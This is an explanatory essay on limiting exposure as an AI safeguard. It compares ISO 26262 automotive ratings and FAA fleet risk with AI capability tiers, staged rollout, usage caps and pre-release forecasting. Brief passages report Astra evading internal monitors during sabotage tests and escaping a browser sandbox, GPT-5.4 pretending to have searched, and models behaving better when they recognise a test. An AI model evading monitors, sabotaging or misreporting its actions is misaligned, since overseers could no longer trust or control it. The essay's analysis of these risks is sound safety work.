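# Limiting exposure as an AI safeguard: staged rollout, access tiers, usage caps and geographic limits

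## Severity, exposure and controllability, and how AI safety levels differ

The harm an AI model does depends on what it can do and how much opportunity it gets to do it. Safety engineers call that opportunity "exposure". A model that can write working cyberattacks poses a much higher risk inside an app that hundreds of millions of people open every week than on its developer's own computers. For a hosted model, which runs on the developer's servers and is used over the internet, exposure consists of how many people use it, who they are, how much they use it, and when and where it is available. Deployment scale is the countable part of exposure, meaning the number of users, requests and running copies.

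Developers and governments can set much of a system's exposure directly. A company can admit a thousand users before it admits a million, vet the people who get the riskier abilities, cap what each account may do in a day, or refuse service in certain countries. AI companies do all of these things, yet the levels in their safety policies depend mostly on what a model can do. Carmakers have long given exposure a formal rating, separate from how severe a harm would be and the chance of averting it, which makes their method a useful place to start.

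### Rating a hazard in a car

ISO 26262 is the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, which means protection against hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adapted it from IEC 61508, an older, more general standard. The rating method is in Part 3 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), and engineers apply it before a detailed design exists. They pair a malfunction, such as steering that locks, with a driving situation, such as driving on a highway, to define a hazardous event. They then rate each event on three scales under clause 6.4.3.

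| Scale | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity (S): injuries | None | Light to moderate | Severe, survival probable | Survival uncertain, or fatal | – |
| Exposure (E): share of operating time spent in the situation | Incredible | Very low, no figure set | Under 1% | 1% to 10% | Over 10% |
| Controllability (C): share of people who could avoid the harm | Controllable in general | Over 99% | 90% to 99% | Under 90% | – |

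The percentages come from Annex B, which is non-binding guidance. An event rated zero on any scale needs no safety level. Each step from E1 to E4 and from C1 to C3 represents roughly a tenfold change in probability.

Engineers can also measure exposure by how often a situation comes up, and the two measures can give different ratings. Driving in reverse takes up under 1% of operating time (E2) but happens on almost every drive (E4). Frequency is the better measure when a dormant fault causes harm as soon as the situation arises.

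Controllability covers anyone who could avert the harm, including a bus passenger who grabs a handrail when the door opens by mistake. If 20 out of 20 test drivers cope with a fault, ISO accepts that as support for a C2 rating, although the result establishes only an 85% success rate at 95% confidence. The same kind of test for C1 would need about 300 drivers with no failures, so expert judgement can be used instead. Brake failure is rated C3, as is a fault in a highly automated function where the driver is out of the loop.

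Together the three ratings fix the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, which runs from A (least strict) to D (strictest). Below A the label is QM, for quality management, and ordinary quality processes are enough. Clause 6.4.3.10 has a table of 36 combinations for this, but the whole table follows from one sum:

If a hazard's severity, exposure and controllability ratings (S + E + C) add up to 10, it is assigned Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) D. A total of 9 gives ASIL C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and 6 or less gives QM (quality management).

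Adding the class numbers works because the classes are logarithmic, so the sum amounts to multiplying probabilities. Each step in severity counts as much as a tenfold change in probability.

A fault that throws a car off the road, probably killing someone, and that fewer than nine in ten drivers could correct is rated S3 for severity and C3 for controllability. If the fault is dangerous in ordinary highway driving, exposure is E4, the three numbers add up to 10, and the level is D. If it matters only on a wet road (E3), the level drops to C. A fault that matters only on snow and ice (E2) gets B, and one that matters only while the car rolls down a mountain pass with the engine off (E1) gets A. The crash is equally deadly in all four cases, but three tenfold cuts in exposure lower the level from the strictest to the mildest.

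Exposure here means how often the driving situation occurs. It doesn't depend on how often the part breaks or on how many cars carry it, and clause 6.4.3.6 bars engineers from counting the cars. An engineer could cheat by splitting "wet road" into "wet road, at night, in a left-hand bend" and so on, until every situation looked rare. Clause 6.4.2.7 rules this out, and ISO suggests grouping similar situations.

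IEC 61508, the parent standard, has a similar risk graph for safety systems in general. It combines the consequence of an accident with how often people are in the danger zone, whether they can get out of the way, and how likely the unwanted event is.

The ASIL then determines how strictly engineers must build the system. They assign the level to a safety goal, and every requirement they derive from that goal inherits it. As the level rises, the standard recommends design and test methods more strongly. Clause 6.4.1.2 matters for the comparison with AI because it has engineers rate the system as if it had no safety mechanisms of its own, so they can't lower the level by citing a safeguard that the level is supposed to require.

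A carmaker mostly has to estimate exposure, because it can't control conditions such as how often it rains. The closest it comes to controlling exposure is under clause 7.4.2.3, which allows engineers to specify a driver warning that shortens the time spent at risk. The developer of a hosted AI model can limit exposure directly, because it decides how many accounts to open.

### What triggers a capability tier

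AI developers sort their models by ability into safety levels called capability tiers. Each tier takes effect once a model can do a specified dangerous thing, and each requires a list of protections. These include safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, classifiers that screen requests and answers, and monitoring. They also include security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it.

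OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two tiers, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, for instance by giving people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It is Critical if it could open an unprecedented route to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

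At the High level, OpenAI must have adequate security during development and adequate safeguards before deployment. At the Critical level, it must also have adequate safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The 2025 text went further and committed the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified what protection would be adequate.

Tiers of this kind are now the norm. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, compares the published policies of twelve companies and finds capability thresholds in nine. Google DeepMind defines its thresholds by the risk a model would pose without any mitigation, and OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses. Both choices follow the logic of the carmakers' rule about safety mechanisms.

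Anthropic's version had a confusingly similar name, AI Safety Levels (ASLs). These were sets of protections that the company had to have ready before its models reached the matching level of capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the company's February 2026 rewrite of this policy, which dropped the escalating ladder of levels and the implied promise to pause, but kept the ASL-3 protections for models that pass its chemical and biological weapons thresholds. One of Anthropic's reasons was that the old ladder gave it an incentive not to notice when a model had crossed a threshold, because declaring this would have triggered very costly measures, or even a pause.

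None of these triggers depends on how many people use the model. The clearest case is OpenAI's Astra, which was unreleased and had no public users. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. It still paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every task in which Astra acted as an agent, including its training.

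OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) published the formal finding on September 1 and based it entirely on what the model did in tests. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of writing exploits for known flaws. When tested on a newer set of 20 serious browser-engine flaws, it also found and used two that nobody had known about. In sessions led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host machine. Two days later, OpenAI released Astra broadly with stronger refusals and monitoring (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use it for the most advanced cybersecurity work. The tier had determined how strong the protections had to be, and OpenAI decided afterwards which users would get which capabilities.

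Anthropic has since moved this approach further from actual use. One of its thresholds concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10 the company declared this threshold met, based on the models it expects to build. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

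Capability tiers have counterparts to the car ratings for severity and controllability, but not exposure. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria. The potential harm must be severe, plausible, measurable and new compared with what people could do with older tools. It must also be immediate or have no feasible remedy, which is close to a C3 controllability rating for cars. None of the five criteria concerns how widely people use the model.

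There are decent reasons to leave exposure out of AI safety levels. When a single successful misuse could kill thousands of people, one malicious user is enough to cause that harm. A developer can also double a model's users or more overnight, but protections take months to build, so a safety level that rose with the number of users would tend to take effect late. And limits on customers don't restrict someone who steals the model's weights.

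Leaving out exposure still causes problems. A model just over a capability threshold gets the full set of protections even if only fifty people use it, while a model just under the threshold does not, even if a billion people do. Capability is also hard to measure near the threshold, whereas a company can at least count accounts. In February, Anthropic (2026) conceded that ruling out one of its research-automation thresholds for Claude Opus 4.6 took more subjective judgements than it would like.

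Controllability carries over to AI less neatly, since there is no driver. The nearest equivalent is the chance that someone can stop or reverse a harm in time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes internal monitoring that aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Fast software can do a lot in an hour, although in the released version of Astra, classifiers can stop suspicious activity automatically. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to attempt sabotage. A fast autonomous agent would probably start at C3 on the carmakers' scale.

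### From internal use to open weights

How far a developer can limit exposure depends on how it releases the model. In 2022 the researcher Toby Shevlane proposed what he called "structured access", in which developers stop publishing powerful systems outright and let people use them at arm's length, under restrictions that users cannot remove by modifying the system. The aim was to keep dangerous abilities from spreading widely while people went on using the safe ones. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) replaced the usual choice between open and closed with six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. She stressed that closed release also has a drawback, because it concentrates power in the companies that hold the models.

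For the purpose of limiting exposure, five positions on that range matter most:

- **Internal use.** Only the developer's staff and its own automated agents run the model. Exposure is small but real, as the controls on Astra in August 2026 show.
- **Limited preview.** A chosen group of outsiders gets access, usually for testing. The developer knows who they are and can end the arrangement.
- **Hosted access.** The public, or paying customers, use the model through an app or a programming interface (API). The weights stay on servers that the developer controls, so it can see requests, add safeguards later, close accounts or withdraw the model.
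- **Controlled download.** Approved recipients get a copy of the weights under a licence. The developer chooses who receives the first copies, but it no longer sees what they do and has little beyond the licence to hold them to.
- **Open weights.** Anyone can download, run and modify the model. The developer cannot call the copies back.

Developers lose the most control between hosted access and controlled download, because users then receive the weights. The type of access also affects the model's capability rating. OpenAI tailors its tests to the access that users will have, and if it plans to release the weights, the tests may include retraining the model as an attacker would. The same model can therefore receive a higher capability rating when its release is more open.

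A developer that hasn't released a model's weights has four main controls, each acting on a different part of exposure. Staged rollout sets how many people have the model at a given date, and the developer decides before each expansion whether to proceed. Trusted access reserves certain abilities, or looser safeguards, for users the developer has vetted. Rate limits and usage caps restrict how much each account can do, per minute or in total. Geographic limits restrict where people can use the model, and some also depend on the user's nationality or the customer's ownership. All four work through the developer's servers, so they don't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

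## How the number of users and uses changes risk

A rough formula is enough to compare what these controls do. To get the expected number of successful misuses of a hosted model, multiply the number of users by the share of them who are malicious, and then by the chance that a malicious user succeeds. That chance depends on how often they try. If each attempt works with probability q, independently of the others, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. So:

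expected successes = users × malicious share × (1 − (1 − q)ᵏ)

Multiplying this by the harm per success gives the expected harm.

As a base case with invented numbers, suppose a model has 10 million users and one in 100,000 is malicious. Each malicious user makes 1,000 attempts, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. Each of the 100 malicious users then has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so about 63 of them would be expected to succeed. If each successful user cost victims $10,000, the expected harm would be about $630,000.

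A user who makes a thousand attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success, succeeds once on average, but some users succeed two or three times and 37% never do. The formula counts people who succeed at least once, which suits a harm such as stealing one particular secret. For scams, where every success means another victim, it is better to count total successes, which are users × malicious share × k × q, or 100.

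Staged rollout changes the number of users, and geographic limits cut it in chosen places. Trusted access changes the malicious share, usage caps change the number of tries per user (k), and safeguards lower the chance that each try succeeds (q). The number of successes is strictly proportional only to the number of users and the malicious share, so a tenfold cut in either lowers it from 63 to 6.3. A tenfold cut in q lowers it to 9.5. If q had started at 1%, cutting it to 0.1% would only have lowered successes from 100 to 63, because most people who get a thousand tries at a weakly protected model will still succeed at least once.

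*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates risk in nine scenarios by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, their chance of success and the damage per attack. In seven of the nine, the AI systems of the time raised the total risk, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

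Unlike the base case, published risk models compare the result with a world without the AI. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) estimates the yearly harm from novices trying to make a dangerous pathogen. It compares their chances of success with and without an AI assistant for each amount of time they spend, and counts only efforts of at least two weeks as attempts. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) counts only the attack volume that AI adds, and multiplies it by an exposure term that depends on how the developer releases the AI. If 20 of the base case's 100 malicious users would have succeeded without the AI, it is responsible for only 43 of the 63 successes.

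The malicious share is probably the hardest number to estimate. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail are well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common they are. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Relative comparisons are therefore more reliable than estimated totals. If the true malicious share is ten times higher, the base case gives 630 successes instead of 63, but halving the number of users still halves the total.

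The formula also treats all malicious users as equally able. Suppose 90 of the 100 have no chance and the other ten succeed in 1% of attempts. The average is still 0.1% per attempt, but the expected number of successes drops from 63 to ten, and shutting out the 90 would not reduce it further. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* accounts for these differences by sorting attackers into five tiers, from low-skill, high-volume criminals to nation-state-level operators.

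In practice, q is not constant either. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each query was to produce a given bad behaviour, and found that the highest probability they observed rose predictably with the number of queries. Someone who sends many more queries will therefore tend to find some that are more likely to produce the behaviour. If they share those queries, different people's attempts are no longer independent, and successes cluster.

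### Harms that add up, and harms where one is enough

Fraud losses add up across users, so cutting the number of users reduces total losses proportionally. In the base case, a tenfold cut reduces losses from $630,000 to $63,000.

If a single success would be a catastrophe, what matters is the chance of at least one. Each of the 10 million users has about a six in a million chance of being a malicious person who succeeds. The number of successes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of rare, independent events. If the expected number is λ, the chance of none is e^(−λ), and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ).

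| Users | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 63 | Practically 100% |
| 1 million | 6.3 | 99.8% |
| 100,000 | 0.63 | 47% |
| 10,000 | 0.063 | 6% |

A company that turned away nine-tenths of its customers would barely reduce the chance of catastrophe. To get that chance below 1%, it would have to limit access to about 1,600 people.

Limiting the number of users works much better once other measures have brought the expected number of successes below one. If safeguards held q to one in a million, the base case would have 0.1 expected successes and a 9.5% chance of at least one. Cutting users tenfold would reduce that chance to 1%, almost in proportion. For catastrophic misuse, a smaller user base therefore can't replace safeguards, but it can reduce the risk a lot when safeguards are already strong.

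Whether one success is "enough" depends on how much harm a second would add. Sixty-three attacks on hospitals are much worse than six, even if six are already intolerable, so anyone who counts expected deaths will want the tenfold cut. Having fewer users also delays the first success. If each malicious user spreads 1,000 attempts evenly over a year, the first success will come after about four days on average with 100 such users, and after about five weeks with ten.

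### Accidents

Some harms can happen without a malicious user. A model may give wrong medical advice, or an AI agent may delete the wrong files. The expected number of accidents is users × uses per user × accident rate per use. If 10 million users each use the model 1,000 times, and one use in 100 million causes a serious accident, there will be about 100 serious accidents.

Vetting users for bad intentions does not reduce the risk of accidental failures, because an honest user is as likely as anyone else to run into the fault. Limiting the number of uses does reduce it, and the expected number of failures falls by the same proportion as the number of uses.

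Accidents this rare are also very hard to find in advance. A trial of a million uses would have about a 1% chance of finding even one. Jones and colleagues designed their forecasting method for this problem, since a model can look safe in a small beta test and still give out dangerous information over billions of requests. They could predict several kinds of bad behaviour at up to a thousand times the number of queries they had tested.

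### Why carmakers can't count cars

The discussion so far counts the number of users as part of the risk. Under the car safety standard ISO 26262, carmakers can't count the number of vehicles that have a given part. Clause 6.4.3.6 requires engineers to rate exposure as if every vehicle had it, so a part's rarity never lowers the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL).

ISO gives no reason in the clause, but it says elsewhere that the assessment focuses on the harm to each person potentially at risk. On that view, the rule makes sense because each person is owed the same protection. If engineers could take the number of cars into account, someone who bought a sports car built in the hundreds might get less carefully engineered brakes than someone who bought a popular hatchback, though both would be in the same danger on the same road.

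The same reasoning applies to AI when the person at risk is the user. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice once in a million conversations will harm more people in total if it has 10 million users than if it has 1,000, but the risk to each user is the same. So a small company shouldn't be held to a lower safety standard just because it has fewer customers.

Misuse is different because most of its victims never chose to use the model. Suppose each of the 63 successes in the base case ruins one person, picked at random from a country of 63 million. Everyone in the country then faces a one-in-a-million risk, which falls to one in ten million with a tenth of the users. Because the number of users determines each person's risk from misuse, a developer that cares about equal protection for each person has to take that number into account.

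The comparison is more complicated for pedestrians, because their danger also depends on how many faulty cars are on the road. ISO still doesn't let engineers count those cars, and instead uses a cautious convention that rates the hazard as though every passing car had the part. AI capability tiers follow a similar convention and also ignore the number of users. This is a reasonable way to decide how good the safeguards should be, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether to open the model to another nine million people.

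### Splitting users into small groups

A developer that counts users can still cheat by splitting them into small groups, a trick that clause 6.4.2.7 rules out for driving situations. It could split the base case's 10 million users into 1,000 groups of 10,000, perhaps by country, subscription plan and month of joining. Each group would have only a 6% chance of a success, which would pass a 10% limit, but the groups together would still produce 63 successes.

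The same thing can happen without any intention to cheat. Ten companies with a million users each might all consider themselves small, but together they would pose the same risk to the public as one company with 10 million users.

ISO allows a lower rating when harm requires several unlikely things at once. One of its examples is a high-voltage system that supplies power when it shouldn't, in a car that has crashed hard enough to set off the airbag, is lying partly in water, and has its high-voltage parts partly exposed. The same reasoning doesn't apply across user groups. An attacker from any one group is enough to cause harm, so the groups' risks add up.

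Separate estimates are still useful when groups differ in ways that affect risk. ISO's guidance has engineers consider a truck tractor driving without its trailer as a separate situation, because the light load on the drive axle makes the tractor less stable. A developer could also estimate the risk from vetted security researchers separately if a smaller share of them are malicious, as long as it adds their risk to everyone else's.

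Johansson and Sanfridson, who work on automated driving, argue that ISO's method isn't directly suited to self-driving cars, because there may be too many relevant situations to list and because the car's own decisions affect its exposure, much as a developer's decisions affect a model's. They propose sorting accidents by consequence and setting a maximum total frequency for each class. Because the limit applies to the total, dividing the situations more finely gains nothing. This approach would suit AI misuse fairly well, with some tolerance for petty fraud and almost none for mass-casualty attacks.

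### Whether access limits should count as external measures

Under clause 6.4.1.2, engineers rate a system without counting its own safety mechanisms. They can, however, count "external measures", which ISO defines as separate and distinct from the system, if these are available and sufficiently independent. For example, engineers rating a fault in the chassis can count electronic stability control, because it helps the driver keep control and doesn't depend on the part that failed.

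Whether a limit on who can use an AI model is internal to the system depends partly on how one defines the system. If the system is the model itself, refusal training is clearly internal, while the software that checks accounts and blocks countries is separate. If the system is the whole hosted service, that software is internal too, and the developer would have to rate the service as if anyone could use it.

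The requirement for independence is harder to meet. A clever prompt may defeat the model's refusals without affecting a cap on accounts, so the cap adds protection against that attack. But someone who steals the weights escapes the refusals, the monitoring and the account checks at once. A company under commercial pressure might also loosen several of these safeguards at the same time. ISO calls failures with a shared cause "dependent failures", and their joint probability isn't the product of their separate probabilities. A developer that multiplies a 1% chance of beating the safeguards by a 1% chance of beating the account checks, and reports a risk of one in 10,000, is assuming that no single cause can defeat both.

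On balance, access limits shouldn't lower the rating that decides how strong a model's protections need to be. The developer should consider them at the next step, when it chooses the protections. A bank's own fraud checks would better qualify as an external measure against AI-written scams, because the AI developer doesn't run them and can't switch them off. ISO also requires engineers to identify any external measure they have assumed and to validate the assumption. An AI company that relies on having only 10,000 users should likewise identify and validate that assumption, and redo its assessment before it admits more.

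### Fleet risk in aviation

Aviation regulators do count the aircraft. When a defect turns up in airliners that are already flying, engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculate the risk with a method that the agency introduced in 2011. The FAA put a revised draft out for comment in March 2025, as the trade association MARPA reported in *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025). The draft, the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, has them work out two main figures:

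individual risk = defects per flight hour × chance that a defect leads to a dangerous outcome × chance of dying in that outcome

fleet risk = individual risk × hours flown per day × days × number of aircraft × people aboard

For a defect that occurs at a constant rate, individual risk is the danger to one passenger in one hour of flight, and it is the same whether ten such aircraft are flying or a thousand. Fleet risk is the number of deaths expected over the remaining life of the fleet if nobody orders a fix. The FAA considers both, with guideline values of one death per 10 million flight hours for individual risk and three expected deaths for fleet risk.

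The FAA gives an invented example in which an entertainment control unit has short-circuited nine times in 8.64 million flight hours. With an average of 335 aircraft each flying 2.1 hours a day for another 33 years, about nine more short circuits are expected. With half as many aircraft, the expected number would be between four and five, but each passenger's risk per hour of flight would be the same.

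For aircraft carrying fewer than 150 people, the FAA replaces the three-death guideline with a guideline of 0.02, based on the share of people aboard who would die. This is equivalent to three deaths on an aircraft carrying 150. Without that change, a 50-seat aircraft could have three times as many expected fatal crashes as a 150-seat one before anyone had to act. The FAA thus takes the number of aircraft into account without giving passengers on small ones a lower standard of safety, which was the worry behind the rule for cars.

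An AI developer could calculate both the risk per user and the total risk. The risk per user would identify a chatbot that is dangerous to the people who talk to it, however few they are. Calculating the total would identify a model that is very safe per user but has so many users that it endangers outsiders.

A regulator can calculate the risk across a fleet and still not limit exposure to it. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed after a faulty sensor led flight-control software to push its nose down. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, an FAA analysis that December predicted more than 15 further fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, then estimated at 4,800 aircraft, unless Boeing fixed the software. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Boeing increased exposure to the known hazard by delivering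 nearly 150 more aircraft in the five months before the second crash, in Ethiopia, which brought the fleet to 387.

The estimate was probably far too low. If 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one per 9,600 aircraft-years, and a fleet of 387 would go about 25 years between crashes. The second crash came five months after the first. That could have been bad luck, but the analysis also assumed that 99 pilots in 100 would react correctly, which the House Transportation Committee considered a gross overestimate. One of Boeing's test pilots had reacted too slowly in a simulator.

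A risk estimate that multiplies many numbers is only as reliable as the least reliable of them. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that the FAA's guidance didn't explain how decision-makers should treat uncertainty in the results. The newer draft of that guidance tells engineers to use best estimates, avoid deliberately cautious ones, and vary one or two inputs to see how much the result changes. ISO tells carmakers to choose the higher class whenever there is reasonable doubt. For AI misuse, where the estimated malicious share could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, ISO's cautious rule seems better for setting the strength of safeguards. Best estimates, with their ranges, are more useful for comparing limits on exposure.

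### Who controls a hosted model

The 737 MAX estimate depended on pilots saving the aircraft. With a hosted model, the people who might still prevent harm are the developer's staff, who can close an account or stop an agent, and outsiders such as the intended victim, a bank or the police.

Safeguards that detect and respond to misuse have to act fast enough to prevent harm. ISO's test for a car's safety mechanisms is that the total time needed to detect a fault and react must be shorter than the time in which the fault could cause a hazardous event. For AI, the time available varies greatly with the type of misuse. A fraud campaign may run for weeks, so a company that responds within an hour can prevent most of the damage. An autonomous agent breaking into a network may need only minutes. If a user has already copied down a dangerous set of instructions, they still have them after the company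 closes the account.

Controllability has a large effect in the base case. Suppose that monitoring catches one failed attempt in a hundred and staff close the account at once. A malicious user's chance of succeeding before being caught is then about 9%, down from 63%, and the expected number of successes falls from 63 to nine. If staff are slow and the user makes another 100 attempts before they act, the expected number rises to about 18. These figures assume that users can't open a new account after being caught.

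A car's controllability doesn't depend on how many cars there are, because each has its own driver, but all users of a hosted model share the same few reviewers. If one user in 10,000 sets off a false alarm each day, 10 million users produce 1,000 false alarms, and a team that can check 100 alerts a day will miss most of the real ones. With a million users, there would be only 100 false alarms, and the same team could check nearly every alert. Limiting the number of users can therefore improve controllability as well as reduce exposure, and treating these as separate factors, as the car ratings do, understates the benefit of the limit.

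The developer can also switch the model off for everyone at once, which no carmaker can do with cars it has already sold. In the base case, that would cut off 9,999,900 honest users to stop 100 malicious ones.

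## Staged rollout and withdrawal

A developer will hesitate to shut down a model that 10 million people use. Staged rollout gives the developer a chance to find problems while the model still has few users.

### One stage, step by step

Suppose a company expects a new model to handle a billion conversations a day, and starts with 100,000 a day for a week.

The developer first has to choose who gets early access. A random sample of ordinary users gives the best preview of full release, because these users will ask for much the same things as everyone else. Volunteers and business partners probably send better bug reports, but they use the model differently from the public.

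The company can then monitor the release by collecting complaints and ratings, running classifiers that flag suspect conversations, and paying people to read a sample of conversations. It will mostly find the kinds of harm it set out to look for.

Before the week starts, the company should also set a stopping rule, a result that will halt the rollout. Suppose it would tolerate one serious case per million conversations. In a week of 700,000 conversations, a model at exactly that limit produces 0.7 cases on average. A rule to stop at the first case would halt that model half the time. A rule to stop at the third would halt it only 3% of the time, but would fail to halt a model five times worse than the limit 32% of the time. Where one case would be a catastrophe, neither rule is any use, and the company has to stop on a near miss, such as a model that gives most of a dangerous procedure before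 a filter cuts it off.

The main reason to write the rule down early is that by the end of the week the company may have a launch date and customers waiting, which is a bad time to start arguing about how many cases are too many.

Finally, the company decides whether to enlarge the group, keep it the same size or withdraw the model. If it retrains the model to fix a fault, the old version's clean record is only weak evidence about the new one, and the count should start again.

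A staged rollout lets a company learn about a harm before it grows and contain it while making a fix. For example, a harm might occur once per million conversations, and the company might need five reports to recognise the pattern and a day to respond. At a billion conversations a day, five cases occur in about seven minutes, and another 1,000 occur while the company responds. At 100,000 conversations a day, five cases take 50 days to build up, and an average of 0.1 more occur during the response. The company learns from the same five cases either way, so nearly all of the reduction in harm comes from containment.

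Learning early matters more when a harm is slow to appear. If each case went unnoticed for a month, a full release would cause 30,000 cases before anyone noticed the first, while the small stage would cause three.

### What a clean first week can show

Fifty days is much longer than a week, so the company in this example would probably finish its first stage without noticing anything. The chance that the first week's 700,000 conversations include no case of a one-in-a-million harm is e^(−0.7), or about 50%.

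Suppose the week is clean. The highest harm rate that is still reasonably compatible with that result is the rate p at which a clean run of n conversations would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

When no cases have been observed, statisticians use the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the rate at about 3 divided by the number of observations, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For a week with 700,000 conversations, the bound is 3/700,000, or about 4.3 cases per million. At a billion conversations a day, that rate would produce about 4,300 cases daily. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but a week without any observed cases can't establish that.

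The same rule gives a decent argument for growing in small steps. If a stage of n conversations is clean and the next stage has ten times as many, the bound allows about 30 cases there, however large n is. A company that goes straight from 100,000 conversations a day to a billion after one clean week could face 30,000 cases in its first week at full release. Growing tenfold each week instead would take four steps and delay the full release by only three weeks.

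Staged rollout will not reveal the rarest harms before wide release, whatever the schedule. To show that a harm occurs less than once per billion conversations, the company would need three billion conversations without it, which would take 82 years at 100,000 a day and three days at full scale. Harms that rare can only be found through wide release, so protecting people from them depends on how fast the company can respond.

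These figures also assume that the company notices every case. If it notices one in ten, the chance of seeing a one-in-a-million harm in the first week drops from 50% to 7%, and a week with no reports could still mean up to 43,000 cases a day at full scale. The company could notice a far smaller share of misuse cases. Someone who loses money to a scam usually doesn't know whether a model wrote the messages, or which one, and so has no reason to complain to its developer.

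A stage that passes without incident is fair evidence about accidents and poor evidence about misuse. A random 1% of the base case's users would include one malicious user on average, but attackers don't have to behave like a random sample. Someone who has found a way past the safeguards has good reason to save it for the wide release, because staff watch a small trial closely and will fix whatever they see. If the first group consists of vetted partners, it may contain no attackers at all. Developers therefore have to test for misuse by hiring people to attack the model.

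### Forecasting beyond the first stage

The rule of three takes only a yes or no from each conversation. The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues gets more out of each query, because a query that the model refused today might still have a one-in-10,000 chance of getting through. The method converts each such probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set:

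score of the worst query among n ≈ a + b × log n

Extending the line gives a forecast for a much larger n. Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect a straight line, but ten points are few, and the forecast changes with the test set.

To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries that might draw out instructions for making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. On four Claude models, they used between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the predictions came within a factor of ten of the true value, but the average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler statistical model had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also guessed too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, 72% of the time, compared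 with 34% for the new method.

Most of those tests measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence. In a smaller and more realistic trial, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would work more than half the time. They also found that the total risk can be high even when no single query is reliable, because many small chances add up.

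In the example, queries increase 10,000-fold from the first week to a week at full scale, ten times the largest jump the researchers tested. Jones and colleagues also assumed that later queries would resemble earlier ones and that attackers would not adapt, a weakness shared by small trials. Their suggestion to keep updating the forecast during deployment seems the most useful for staged rollout. A developer could refit the line after each stage and estimate how much further it can expand access at low risk.

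OpenAI has since tried a first stage that exposes no users to the new model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. They graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use, and later compared the results with what happened after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of the GPT-5 series.

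OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that, when the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half from one model to the next, simulating deployment predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, was right 54% of the time on the same categories. The simulation's typical forecast of a rate was off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, though, the simulation was on average no more accurate than assuming no change from the previous model, partly because little had changed.

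The simulation also badly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute this mostly to differences between the simulated setting and the live service. They estimate that their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the two had matched perfectly. They found little error from using conversations with an older model, but all the models in the study were closely related. A model with new abilities may attract uses that don't appear in old conversations.

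Models are also less likely to recognise replayed real conversations as tests, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled nearly all of the conventional test transcripts as tests, but only 5.1% of the simulated transcripts and 5.4% of the real ones.

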